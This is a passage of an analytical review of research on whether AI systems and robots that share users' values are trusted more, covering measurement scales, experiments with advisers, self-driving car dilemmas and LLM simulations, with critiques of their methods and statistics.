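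Using answers from 658 people, they expressed each difference as an effect size, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Understanding | Manifestation | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful and risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Correct and mistaken travel agent | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Manifestation changed much more than understanding in both pairs. This is some evidence that the two scores measure different impressions and not just reactions to wording. Understanding may have changed less because a video of a left turn gives viewers little information about whether a car "knows why I prefer a certain action". On the short form, the difference in understanding between the two cars was no longer statistically significant.

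### Ways of measuring trust, and what they miss

Trust, by contrast, has too many measures. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty. The most common was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often with a single question. Studies of value match use several of the better-known measures.

| Measure | What users do | What it misses |
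| --- | --- | --- |
| Körber's Trust in Automation | Rate 19 statements, usually after the task | Changes during the task, and the reason for a high or low total |
| Muir's questionnaire | Rate how well and how predictably the system works, and overall trust | Whether the user accepts the system's aims |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale, as Mehrotra and colleagues used it | Rate general trust, benevolence and willingness | Competence |
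| Slider during a task | Give a number after each decision | The reason for the number |
| Recommendations followed | Decide whether to take each piece of advice | What users would have done without the advice |

Körber's questionnaire has separate parts for competence, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, trust itself and the user's general readiness to trust. A value match should mainly affect users' ratings of the developers' intentions, so a study that reports only the total score can miss the effect.

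McGrath and colleagues tested another questionnaire with nearly the same name, the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale of Jian and colleagues, using stories about an assistant that recommends phone plans. In one study, an assistant that recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data got an average trust score of 3.4 out of 7, against 5.0 for a good assistant. In another study, an assistant that put paying sponsors first without telling the user scored 2.8, against 5.1 for a good one. An overall score of about 3 could therefore come from an assistant that is bad at its job or from one that is working for somebody else. McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version, which asks about confidence, reliability and trust. Its scores are also lower for both faults, but it has no item about integrity.

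Muir's questions are mostly about how well a machine works. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) gives a five-question version, covering whether the robot performs its function properly, behaves predictably, can be counted on and responds consistently, and how much the user trusts it overall. The teacher could rate the assistant highly on the first four, since it refuses extensions correctly, predictably and every time.

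The Human-Computer Trust Scale comes closer to values, but that means it may overlap with measures of value similarity. Mehrotra and colleagues left out competence because all five of their agents had the same facts. They did measure benevolence, and they say value similarity could be seen as part of it. If so, the correlation of 0.47 they found between perceived similarity and benevolence is partly a correlation of value similarity with itself.

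Questionnaires at the end of a task rely on memory and, according to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), may not capture how trust changed from moment to moment. Repeated ratings on a slider can capture those changes. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), participants searched forty sites with a robot's advice and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each one. The rating screen showed them the advice, their choice and whether there had been a threat, so a low rating may reflect one unlucky search. Frequent ratings also interrupt the task, although in this study the clock stopped while people answered.

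Researchers can count how many recommendations people follow instead of asking them questions, but people can agree with a recommendation without relying on it. In the search study, participants agreed most often with a robot that had learned their priorities, yet they made much the same choices whichever robot advised them. The robot had learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. Kohn and colleagues describe studies that address this problem by recording people's choices before they see the advice and then counting only the cases in which they switch. They also warn that busy people, like the teacher with three hundred unread messages, may rely on a system because they have no attention to spare.

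Even a genuine switch doesn't show whether the user trusts the system. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system when only one of them considers it trustworthy. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* summarises research in which trust ratings match behaviour in some studies but not in others. One team found such a large gap among people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot's help that they called it the "trust reliance paradox". A study of value match therefore needs to measure both ratings and behaviour. It also needs to record how often the system was right, because neither measure shows whether trust was appropriate.

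### Is perceived match just another name for trust?

A correlation between perceived match and trust would be uninformative if the two questionnaires measured the same thing. Hegemann and colleagues gave 225 people both their own scale and Körber's. Manifestation correlated with total trust at 0.64 and understanding at 0.60. A correlation of 0.64 means that one score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other, so the two are closely related but far from identical.

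The researchers also calculated a ratio that compares how strongly items from two different scales correlate with each other to how strongly items within the same scale correlate. A ratio near 1 means that the scales can't be told apart, and the researchers treated scales with a ratio below 0.85 as distinct. The ratios with the part of Körber's questionnaire that measures trust itself were 0.63 for manifestation and 0.65 for understanding, both well below the cutoff, so perceived match and trust count as distinct by this test.

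The correlations may overstate the connection between perceived similarity and trust. Each of the 225 people had seen a good or a bad version of a system and rated it on every questionnaire in one sitting. A wrong destination lowers both scores, which produces a correlation even if neither impression affects the other. Earlier results with the six questions from risk research also varied widely. Twyman and colleagues found correlations between perceived similarity and trust of only 0.25 and 0.30, less than half of those in the nuclear waste studies. They suggest that the wider range of hazards in their study may explain the difference. The feedback on accuracy may also have mattered, since it gave their students something besides values to base their trust on.

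### Values or competence?

The highest ratio was 0.76, between manifestation and perceived reliability and competence. The ratio between manifestation and the developers' intentions was only 0.48. So manifestation, the part of the scale meant to measure whether a system acts on the user's values, is more closely related to whether users think the system works than to whether they think its developers mean well.

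This is unsurprising given the items. None of the 13 contains the word "value". A user can be disappointed by how a system interpreted their input, or find that the outcome missed their aim, either because the system has different priorities or because it made a mistake. Three of the five manifestation items, including these two, come from a study of design software, where they measured how well the output fitted what the user had in mind. The travel agent that chose Ontario is similarly ambiguous. Ignoring the budget might count as a difference in priorities, but confusing two cities called London is an error. The two travel agents produced a slightly larger effect than the two cars, which at least differed in how much risk they took.

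Hegemann and colleagues expected the overlap with reliability, since both scores concern whether the system produces the outcomes a user wants. They argue that users cannot observe a system's values directly and must infer them from what it does in a particular situation. They add that confidence in a system's abilities does not establish that its behaviour reflects what matters to the user. They also note that a system with a high understanding score and a low manifestation score may have lacked the ability or permission to act on what it understood. This is a fair defence of asking about behaviour, but it means that a low manifestation score can have causes unrelated to values, and the scale cannot identify the cause.

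The researchers also note other limitations: participants watched videos or read text instead of using a system, all of them were English speakers in the US or the UK, and the short form still needs testing on new people. Hegemann and colleagues suggest using the scale to train AI systems, but warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn only to seem understanding.

For research on trust, the overlap with competence is the most serious of these problems. If one assistant scores higher than another on both perceived alignment and trust, users may trust it simply because it made fewer mistakes. Twyman and colleagues avoided this by varying their advisers' accuracy and values separately. The same could be done with the travel agent. One version would make no errors and book the correct London, but choose a five-star hotel for a traveller who wanted to save money. Another would look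 for cheap rooms but get the dates wrong. The care robot in the first study came close to the error-free version, because it pursued somebody else's goals, but Hegemann and colleagues used it only to select items.

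## Testing agents that state different values

A fair test of whether shared values raise trust has to change an agent's values without changing how well it does its job. Mehrotra and colleagues attempted this in 2021 with five scripted advisers. Participants most trusted the advisers they found most like themselves. But the researchers did not manage to control which adviser each participant found most similar, so the result does not establish that similarity caused the trust.

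### Five advisers for one rescue

The researchers recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and kept the 89 who passed an attention check, all aged 22 to 32. They used Schwartz's questionnaire to rank each participant's ten values, and asked participants to break any ties that mattered. The five agents ranged from A, based on the participant's two highest-ranked values, to E, based on the two lowest. Since people rank values differently, one participant's agent A could promote the same value as another's agent E.

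In the scenario, participants had to enter a building to free a hostage. Beforehand, each agent advised them in a chat window, with the agents appearing in random order. All of them reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear and a shield, and they differed only in what they said next. The agent whose values were security and self-direction told participants to follow protocol and "hand over the kidnapper to the police", but added that "it's up to you what equipment you want to take inside the building".

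After each agent gave advice, participants rated how similar the agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. At the end, they chose one agent to take into the building.

The rank correlation between similarity and trust was 0.46. Ignoring ties, if we take two of the ratings at random, the agent rated more similar is also rated more trustworthy about 73% of the time. In a regression, similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust (*r*² = 0.31), and predictions of trust were typically off by about one point on a five-point scale.

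More than 72% of participants chose the agent they had rated highest on both similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned values they shared with the agent, and 23% said its advice was balanced. One participant expected agent A would "back me in my decisions", which sounds more like a hope for support than a prediction that the agent would judge well.

### The closest agent did not seem closest

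The design was meant to make agent A seem most similar to participants and agent E least similar, but participants rated both B and C as more similar to themselves than A. The researchers acknowledged that the manipulation had failed, set the five categories aside and analysed only the ratings.

The remaining evidence is a correlation between two opinions that the same person gave about the same agent within minutes, so we can't tell which opinion came first. The paper's conclusion that people will trust an agent more if it has similar values therefore goes beyond its evidence. The experiment also doesn't show that designing an agent to match its user's values has no effect on trust, because participants may not have noticed the difference that the researchers intended.

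Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the scenario partly caused this result. Among participants who felt closer to B than to A, A had most often promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while B had most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Someone may care deeply about nature and independent thought, but find that neither matters much when facing a kidnapper. This fits the theory that only the values active in a situation matter, though the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They also suggest that participants saw different values in the advice than its writers intended. The writers had needed three rounds to agree on the wording.

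Some of the similarity ratings may also reflect how moderate an agent sounded, because of how the values were paired. Security and self-direction lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so an agent that promotes both will tell people to follow the rules but use their own judgement, which almost anyone could agree with. One participant praised agent B for showing "a balance of risk taking and following protocol". An agent that promotes two neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, will sound more one-sided.

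### Five ratings from each person

The analysis also does not account for who gave each rating. Each participant rated five agents, but the correlations pool 436 ratings as if each came from a different person. The regression has similarity as its only predictor and no term for the participant. Mehrotra and colleagues report that it passed a set of standard checks, but these do not correct for repeated ratings by the same person.

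Some people give high ratings to everything, so pooling ratings from different participants can create a misleading correlation between similarity and trust. Suppose one participant gives every agent a 4 for both, and another gives every agent a 2 for both. Their pooled ratings are perfectly correlated, although neither rated the agents differently. Pooling can also make a result look more certain than it is, because five ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of five people.

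A simple remedy is to subtract each person's average from their ratings before correlating them, so that the result depends only on how that person rated each agent relative to their own average. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) posted the raw data in *Data underlying the publication*, so anyone can run this analysis. Generous rating affects the choice of agent less, since a generous rater still has to pick one. I therefore expect some correlation to remain, though both of the things being correlated would still be opinions.

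### Separating the match from the values and the users

Even if the manipulation succeeds, a study with only one kind of agent or one kind of user can give misleading results. Users may trust a matching agent because its values appeal to nearly everyone, or because they trust nearly every system, and researchers could mistake either for an effect of the match.

In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts, for example about a favourite food, while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some participants first saw a bar chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers had made from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions in the World Values Survey. The chart was the same whatever the participant's own values were. The AI supplied 24% of the final text for participants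 who saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values, compared with 36% for those who saw no chart. The drop was smaller and not statistically reliable in the two groups who answered the questions first.

Among participants who saw the chart, those whose own answers differed more from the AI's also relied on it less. Mismatch could explain this, but so could traits of the users, because the AI's profile was the same for everyone and only the user's answers affected the size of the difference. People with unusual values for this sample might rely less on any AI. Nationality could also explain some of the pattern. Across the whole study, the AI supplied 44% of the Indian participants' text and 18% of the Americans', and the regression that linked value differences to reliance did not include country.

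Users' values can also affect their attitude to AI as a whole. Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson (2026), in *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI*, surveyed 215 students and professionals between October 2023 and July 2024. Respondents who said that using a language model "runs counter to my own values" were less inclined to think that using one to support their decisions was a good idea. Trust alone explained about 37% of the variation in whether respondents thought it was a good idea. Adding usefulness explained another 7.5 percentage points, and adding values another 1.7. Because values overlapped with the other two measures and entered the model last, the 1.7 points cover only what values explained beyond trust and usefulness. Still, this is modest support for the paper's title, which calls values a "missing link". These respondents also objected to using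 language models at all, so a chatbot with a different value profile might not have changed their minds.

A crossed design can separate these influences. Researchers recruit users with different values and randomly assign them to agents with different values, so that every kind of user interacts with every kind of agent. The table shows invented mean trust ratings for such a study, on a scale from 1 to 7.

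| Invented data | Agent that states benevolence | Agent that states achievement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who put benevolence first | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| Users who put achievement first | 4.8 | 4.4 |

The benevolent agent gets more trust from both groups, averaging 5.3 against 4.3. That difference of 1.0 is the general appeal of benevolence. Users who put benevolence first are also more trusting overall, averaging 5.0 against 4.6. To find the effect of the match, we compare the two matching cells with the two mismatching ones:

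match effect = (5.8 + 4.4)/2 − (4.2 + 4.8)/2 = 5.1 − 4.5 = 0.6

The effect of the agent's values depends on the user's values, which statisticians call an interaction. The interaction is present here even though achievement-minded users trust the benevolent agent more than the agent that shares their priority.

A study that didn't test both kinds of user with both agents would get the effect of a match wrong. If it recruited only users who put benevolence first, it would report a match effect of 1.6, most of which is the appeal of benevolence. If it recruited only users who put achievement first, it would find that a match lowers trust by 0.4. If every user met the benevolent agent, as every user in the study by Gao and colleagues met the same profile, it would find a difference of 1.0 between matched and unmatched users but could not show how much of this came from some users being more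 trusting in general.

The crossed design is also limited because researchers can randomly assign agents but not users' values. For example, people who put achievement first may also be younger, and younger people may prefer brisk advice whatever values it expresses. Using several pairs of values makes such an explanation for a difference in trust less likely, because a similar coincidence would have to occur with each pair.

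### Writing agents that differ only in their values

A crossed design doesn't help if participants cannot tell which values an agent is promoting, so researchers should test the wording on other people first. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues did this for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, the newest experiment of this kind, published in November 2026. They had 42 people read 80 replies to everyday dilemmas and identify the recommendation and the value behind each. A reply passed only if at least 85% of the judgements were correct and readers who rejected the value recognised it about as well as readers who shared it.

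The main study measured the values of 121 people and showed them advisers that differed in what they recommended and why. In one dilemma, the user can attend a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Suppose the user ranks benevolence above achievement. One adviser says to go because being there shows care. The second says to go because it will strengthen the user's reputation. The third says to stay home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

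Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. Across eight dilemmas, 40% of their choices went to the adviser that shared their reason but made the opposite recommendation. Another 31% went to the adviser that matched them on both, and 29% to the one that matched only on the recommendation.

Comparing the last two advisers best isolates the effect of stated values, because they make the same recommendation and differ only in the value they appeal to. The gap was 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 7.2), so the study found no reliable advantage for a matching reason when the recommendation stayed the same. The 40% is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues wrote replies that mismatched in both value and recommendation but did not show them to users, so the experiment doesn't show whether people liked the shared values or the unexpected recommendation.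 They also inferred what each user would decide from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some users may have wanted to stay home all along.

The preference also faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks. No adviser was reliably ahead, and people increasingly chose none of them, doing so in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. Choosing an adviser differs from rating one's trust in it, but the refusals suggest that people who like an adviser's reasons may still not let it decide for them.

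Researchers need to match the agents' competence as closely as their wording. Giving the hostage agents the same facts was not enough, because participants could also judge competence from the advice on how to deal with the kidnapper, and might have found some of it reckless. In a test of the teacher's assistant, a version that stresses care and a version that stresses consistency should read the rules equally well and write equally clear mail. Separate readers could confirm this by rating both versions for skill alone.

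The order of the questions matters too. If participants rate trust first, they may adjust their similarity rating to fit. Asking about similarity first avoids this, but it may prompt people to base their trust on values they would otherwise have ignored. The safest option is to have one group rate similarity and a comparable group rate trust. The researchers can then check that the agents seemed as similar as intended without influencing the trust ratings, but they cannot link the two ratings within one person.

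*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a chatbot's influence can depend on its user's politics. The researchers randomly assigned 336 Americans to discuss defence spending in 2024 with a chatbot that favoured a cut, favoured an increase or stayed neutral. All three versions used the same facts. Liberals tended to move towards the position of the chatbot that favoured a cut, while a third of conservatives resisted it. Over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase.

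So the chatbot's effect depended on the user's politics. However, each value frame was paired with a particular conclusion, and a liberal who wanted lower spending might have rejected an argument for higher spending whatever values it appealed to. Wise and colleagues also measured changes of opinion, not trust, and inferred the pattern of resistance from reading the conversations. Another 178 people, over a third of those recruited, did not complete the study.

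### Language models in place of participants

Testing every pairing of ten values requires a hundred combinations of user and agent, which is more practical with simulated people than with real ones. Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) did this in *Value-based large language model agent simulation for mutual evaluation of trust*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced many times. They told each agent to play a person who gives one value extreme importance, paired every value with every other and with itself, and had each pair exchange ten messages. The agents discussed either their hobbies or what to prioritise in a house they would share. Each agent then rated the other on three questions about trust, on a five-point scale. The researchers ran every conversation ten times in English and ten times in Japanese.

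| Values of the two agents | English, housing | English, hobbies | Japanese, housing | Japanese, hobbies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Closely related, such as power and achievement | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| Neither close nor opposed | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed, such as power and universalism | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

Trust generally rose with the similarity of the agents' values, and in English the differences were very large. Agents that stood for universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity or security also tended to give and receive more trust. A crossed design can detect this kind of general effect, which probably explains little of the gap in trust between identical and opposed pairs because both groups include all the values.

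The differences were much smaller in Japanese, and for hobbies the opposed pairs scored slightly above the middle group. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the model reflected a Japanese emphasis on harmony. But their preliminary tests showed that the model expressed its assigned values less strongly in Japanese, which would by itself shrink the differences.

These results are informative about the model but weak evidence about people. Language models learn from human writing, which often shows similar people as friends and dissimilar people in conflict, so an agent can reproduce the idea that similar people trust each other whether or not a real user would trust a matching assistant. The instructions also produced caricatures. In the English housing task, agents devoted to hedonism gave agents devoted to conformity an average trust score of 1.0, the lowest possible. People can also lose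 money, time or safety by trusting the wrong party, and Sakamoto and colleagues point out that an agent has no such reason for caution. The study's 4,400 ratings for the ten values all came from one model, so repeating the conversations is no substitute for recruiting more people.

Simulated raters are more useful for preparing an experiment. They can show that an agent's replies don't convey its values, or that one version of its advice sounds more capable than another, before researchers pay participants. Park and colleagues used a language model to check that each reply expressed the intended recommendation and reason, and then had the 42 human readers check the replies again.

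## Testing systems that make the user's moral choice or the opposite one

Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi, of Doshisha University in Japan, ran six experiments that asked participants directly what should be done in a moral dilemma, whereas Park and colleagues inferred users' decisions from a questionnaire. Participants then read that a system had faced the same dilemma and made either their choice or the opposite one, and they rated how much they trusted it. Five of the experiments were about self-driving cars and one was about a medical AI.

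Most of their dilemmas are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarianism favours diverting the trolley, because it holds that the right choice is the one that does the most good overall. Deontology favours leaving the trolley alone, because it holds that people have duties, such as not deliberately harming anyone, even when breaking them would do more good.

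### What the method gains and what it gives up

Participants can easily tell what the system did, because the car hit either five people or one. The advisers in the hostage experiment were much harder to interpret. The match also depends on the participant's own answer, so the same swerve can match one person's choice and not another's. The method can therefore work as a crossed design if enough people choose each option.

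It matters that participants give their own choice before reading the car's, because otherwise some might adopt the car's choice and the researchers would count them as matched. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) concludes that an AI's reasoned justifications can shape people's moral judgements.

The method gives up a good deal of realism. Participants don't ride in the car or risk anything by trusting it, and they judge it on one extreme event. Yokoi's thesis summary, *自動運転車に対する信頼の規定因の検討* ("determinants of trust in self-driving cars"), defends written scenarios as a way to control other influences in a first test.

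One choice is also weak evidence of a person's values. Yokoi treats the choice as a value because it determines whom to protect. But *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), which pools more than ten thousand decisions, found that people leaned towards deontological choices when they had less time, and favoured the passenger or the pedestrian depending on whose perspective they took. People can also make the same choice for different reasons, as the teacher and the assistant did when both refused routine extension requests. *A moral Turing test* (2026) notes that someone who refuses to sacrifice a person may be acting from emotional aversion rather than principle.

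### Medical care and transport

The series grew out of research on medical AI. Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018), in *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, asked people to imagine an AI or a human who either shared their treatment policy or did not. In the first study, with 165 participants, a shared policy raised trust in both the AI and the human, although people trusted the AI less overall. A second study, with 139 participants and a better manipulation check, found mostly the same results.

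*The Effect of Value Similarity on Trust in the Automation Systems* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) reports two experiments that used moral choices to test the same idea. In the first, 270 students considered a car whose brakes fail. It can go straight and hit two pedestrians, or change lanes and hit one. About 70% chose to change lanes. The second asked 605 university graduates whether a hospital should first treat one patient who is already there or two who arrive later. About 80% chose the patient who was already there, which the researchers counted as the deontological choice.

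In both experiments, participants trusted a system more if it made the same choice they did, whichever choice that was. Overall, students trusted the car about as much as a human driver, while the graduates trusted the medical AI less than a human doctor, according to Yokoi's *2020 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*.

### The car experiments that gave a different answer

*Trust in Autonomous Cars* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2020) reports three experiments with students in which a car that made the student's moral choice seemed to gain trust only when that choice was utilitarian. In the first, the car could go straight and hit five people or change lanes and hit one. Students who wanted it to change lanes trusted it much more when it did. In the other two, the car would hit a woman and her baby if it changed lanes to save the five. Most students now wanted it to go straight, but they trusted a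 car that did so about as much as one that changed lanes.

| Published | System and participants | Dilemma | Majority choice | Did a match raise trust? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | Car, 128 students | Five people or one | About 80% utilitarian | Yes, for a utilitarian match |
| 2020 | Car, 71 students | Five people, or a woman and baby | About 80% deontological | No evidence for a deontological match |
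| 2020 | Car, 196 students | Five people, or a woman and baby | About 60% deontological | No evidence for a deontological match |
| 2021 | Car, 270 students | Two people or one | About 70% utilitarian | Yes, for both |
| 2021 | Medical AI, 605 graduates | Two later patients or one earlier patient | About 80% deontological | Yes, for both |

The 2020 experiments also included human drivers. Participants who preferred the deontological action trusted a car less than a human driver, even when the car took that action. Yokoi suspected that these participants wanted a driver who could feel for the victims.

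Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021) tested this in a follow-up, also called *Trust in autonomous cars*, with 609 graduates and the woman-and-baby dilemma. Both kinds of match raised trust, so the earlier difference between them did not replicate. Participants saw the car as unable to feel sympathy, and a mediation analysis linked this to lower trust in it. The researchers measured beliefs about sympathy but did not vary them, so this link is a correlation. It would explain why people trust a car less than a human, but not why they would ignore whether the car made the same choice they did.

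### Why a deontological match might have seemed not to matter

Low statistical power is probably the best explanation. In the experiment with 71 students, about 57 chose the deontological option. The researchers divided participants between matching and opposite choices and between cars and human drivers, so with equal groups the comparison for cars would have about 14 people per group. If a match raised trust by half a standard deviation, a test of that size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The experiment with 196 students would have about 29 people per group and would detect the effect a little under half the time. The two experiments would both miss it about 40% of the time.

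A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that matching has no effect. With 29 people in each group, even an observed difference of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.5 standard deviations. To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude every effect they would care about.

To show that two effects differ, researchers have to test the difference directly, preferably in the same dilemma. It is not enough for one to be significant and the other not. The 2020 experiments found an effect of a utilitarian match in one dilemma and looked for an effect of a deontological match in another. Yokoi accepts that the effect of a deontological match may depend on the scenario, but concludes from all six experiments that both kinds of match raise trust.

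People may also trust a car more because it saves more lives, whether or not it matches their own choice. Suppose a match adds *m* to trust and saving more lives adds *o*. For participants who would save the five, the matching car also saves more lives, so they trust it more than the other car by *m* + *o*. For participants who would go straight, the matching car lets more people die, so the difference is *m* − *o*. If *m* and *o* are both 0.5, the first group shows an effect of 1 and the second shows none, although the match adds 0.5 in both groups.

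Comparing both groups would separate *m* from *o*, but only about 26 of the 128 students in the first car experiment chose the deontological option. The outcome also does not explain the woman-and-baby results very well. Most students wanted the car to spare the mother and child, so the outcome's general appeal may have favoured the deontological car.

Some people may doubt that a machine can hold a duty. A car that goes straight may be following a principle, or it may just have failed to react. Someone who wanted to spare the baby out of compassion may then see no shared value in a car that stayed in its lane. Yet people don't seem to object to machines that apply moral rules. In one experiment with 302 participants in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), the average preference for an AI was 46.9 for a moral compliance role and 34.5 for a moral decision-making role.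 Participants asked about compliance were also more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%).

Beliefs about a machine's feelings can also change with how it communicates. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people facing minor dilemmas tended to attribute more capacity for moral emotion to a warm chatbot. In severe dilemmas, they attributed more to a competent-sounding one, especially when it recommended the utilitarian option. A two-sentence description of a car gives people much less information on which to base such beliefs.

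### A study in which the mismatched car won

In *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust*, Chen, Zu and Song (2023) report that some people trusted a car more when its morality differed from theirs. They recruited participants online in China in March 2022 and used a questionnaire to select 200 who scored high on utilitarianism and low on deontology, or the reverse. Each participant watched a video of a car that either changed its route and hit one person or went straight and hit five. The table shows average trust on a five-point scale.

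| | Utilitarian car (hits one) | Deontological car (hits five) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian participants | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| Deontological participants | 3.08 | 2.99 |

Comparing the matching cells with the mismatching ones gives

match effect = (3.36 + 2.99)/2 − (3.80 + 3.08)/2 = −0.265

Based on the published group sizes and standard deviations, the 95% interval for the effect of matching on trust runs from about −0.53 to 0, so the evidence that matching lowers trust is weak overall. That evidence comes almost entirely from the utilitarian participants, who trusted the deontological car 0.44 points more than the utilitarian one.

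Chen and colleagues also examined why utilitarian participants generally trusted self-driving cars more. These participants saw more value in the cars (a coefficient of 0.460) and less risk (−0.403). Trust rose with perceived value (0.753) and fell with perceived risk (−0.219). Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives 0.460 × 0.753 ≈ 0.35 through value and −0.403 × −0.219 ≈ 0.09 through risk. Both paths therefore link being utilitarian to more trust, although Chen and colleagues call the path through risk negative. The car's morality changed how strongly a person's moral type was related to perceived value and risk. Participants rated value, risk and trust in the same questionnaire, so these paths don't establish causation.

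Chen and colleagues explain the preference for a deontological car by self-interest, because people who make utilitarian choices themselves may want partners who stick to the rules. They connect this with a well-known conflict in attitudes to self-driving cars. Participants in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, but Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people would prefer to ride in a car that protects its passengers. Their own videos, however, contrasted five people on the road with one, and it is unclear what a selfish passenger would gain from hitting the five.

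The participants this study labeled "utilitarian" may also not have held utilitarian values. To confirm each person's type, the researchers asked participants whether they would secretly report a friend's mistake to beat the friend to a position at work. They counted reporting as utilitarian, but it looks more like ambition than concern for the general good. They did not ask participants what the car should do, so a "utilitarian" participant may not have wanted it to swerve.

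The paper also contradicts itself. One passage reports that utilitarian participants with a utilitarian car had the highest trust, but the means show that they did not. Another reports that deontological participants trusted the utilitarian car more than utilitarian participants did, but their mean was 3.08, compared with 3.36 for utilitarian participants. The text counts 107 deontological and 93 utilitarian participants, while the group table adds up to 94 and 106. Because participants were chosen for scoring high on one moral scale and low on the other, the two scores should be negatively correlated, but the reported correlation is +0.418. Until someone resolves these problems, the study is poor evidence against an effect of matching.

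### Newer tests of agreement

The closest recent test used advisers instead of cars. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) showed British participants dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a hidden group. Participants gave their own judgement on a seven-point scale, read advice from an AI or a human expert, and rated how trustworthy the adviser was. The two main studies included 1,008 and 1,030 people.

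Agreement strongly predicted trust, with standardised coefficients from 0.48 to 0.63, and the relationship did not differ reliably between AI and human advisers. This supports the 2018 medical study's suggestion that a shared judgement affects trust in machines much as it affects trust in people. But participants trusted the AI less overall, and after agreeing with it they were less confident of agreeing next time than after agreeing with a human. They seem to have treated one shared choice as weaker evidence of an AI's values than of a person's.

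Participants expected AI to give utilitarian advice and trusted surprising advice less, which could put a deontological machine at a disadvantage. But in dilemmas about sacrificing someone, people trusted non-utilitarian advisers more, even after the researchers accounted for agreement. The signs of the published coefficients also suggest that agreement mattered somewhat less for non-utilitarian advice. A weaker version of the 2020 asymmetry may therefore be real, in which both kinds of match raise trust but disagreement reduces trust less when the system has refused to harm someone.

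Political beliefs produce a similar pattern. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments in which 804 people were told about an AI that flagged unusual decisions, such as a loan manager rejecting same-sex couples more often than expected. People trusted the AI more when its verdict suited their politics, whatever they thought of AI in general. The AI in these stories only detected statistical patterns, so people may have taken a verdict they liked as a sign that the AI was accurate, without attributing any values to the AI.

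### Integrity and willingness to ride

Higher trust matters to carmakers mainly if it makes people willing to use the cars. In a 2020 survey of 1,691 Americans, people were more willing to ride in a self-driving car if they thought the car itself would do the right thing and had good intentions. This belief predicted willingness almost as strongly as the belief that the car drove well (coefficients of 0.31 and 0.37). Belief in the manufacturer's integrity made no reliable difference. In a companion survey about airplanes, belief in the aircraft's integrity made no reliable difference either, perhaps because passengers look to the pilot for integrity.

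A further experiment with 938 people tested whether messages could change these attitudes. Support for policies that favour self-driving cars averaged 4.02 out of 6 among people who read that a car or its maker had integrity, and 3.77 among those who read that it lacked integrity. The messages described concern for passengers' safety, openness and regard for the public interest. Almost everyone wants these qualities, so the experiment shows that apparent good character increases acceptance, but it doesn't show that matching the individual user's values does.

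Yokoi acknowledges that the six moral-choice experiments never compared matching the user's choice with safety or accurate driving, so we can't tell from them how much a match would matter to a car buyer. A match would also be difficult to provide, because people's choices depend on the situation. About 80% of students wanted the utilitarian choice when one person stood in the other lane, but only 20% to 40% did when a woman with a baby stood there. A car that learned its owner's choice in the first case would often choose wrongly in the second. Carmakers may find it easier to match everyday preferences, such as how cautiously to drive, which owners can observe and correct on every trip.

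## Building a robot that learns its user's priorities

A car or robot must learn its user's everyday preferences before it can match them. Shreyas Bhat, Joseph Lyons, Cong Shi and Xi Jessie Yang built a robot that infers a user's priorities from their decisions, and tested whether people trust it more when it adopts those priorities. Participants trusted it much more than robots whose priorities suited few of them, but no more than robots whose priorities already suited most of them.

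*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* defines value alignment narrowly, as agreement on goals within a task. The robot learns only a reward weight, a single number for how much the user cares about health relative to time. This is closer to a goal than to a value such as benevolence, but it lets researchers compute the actual match by comparing two numbers.

### A search with two costs

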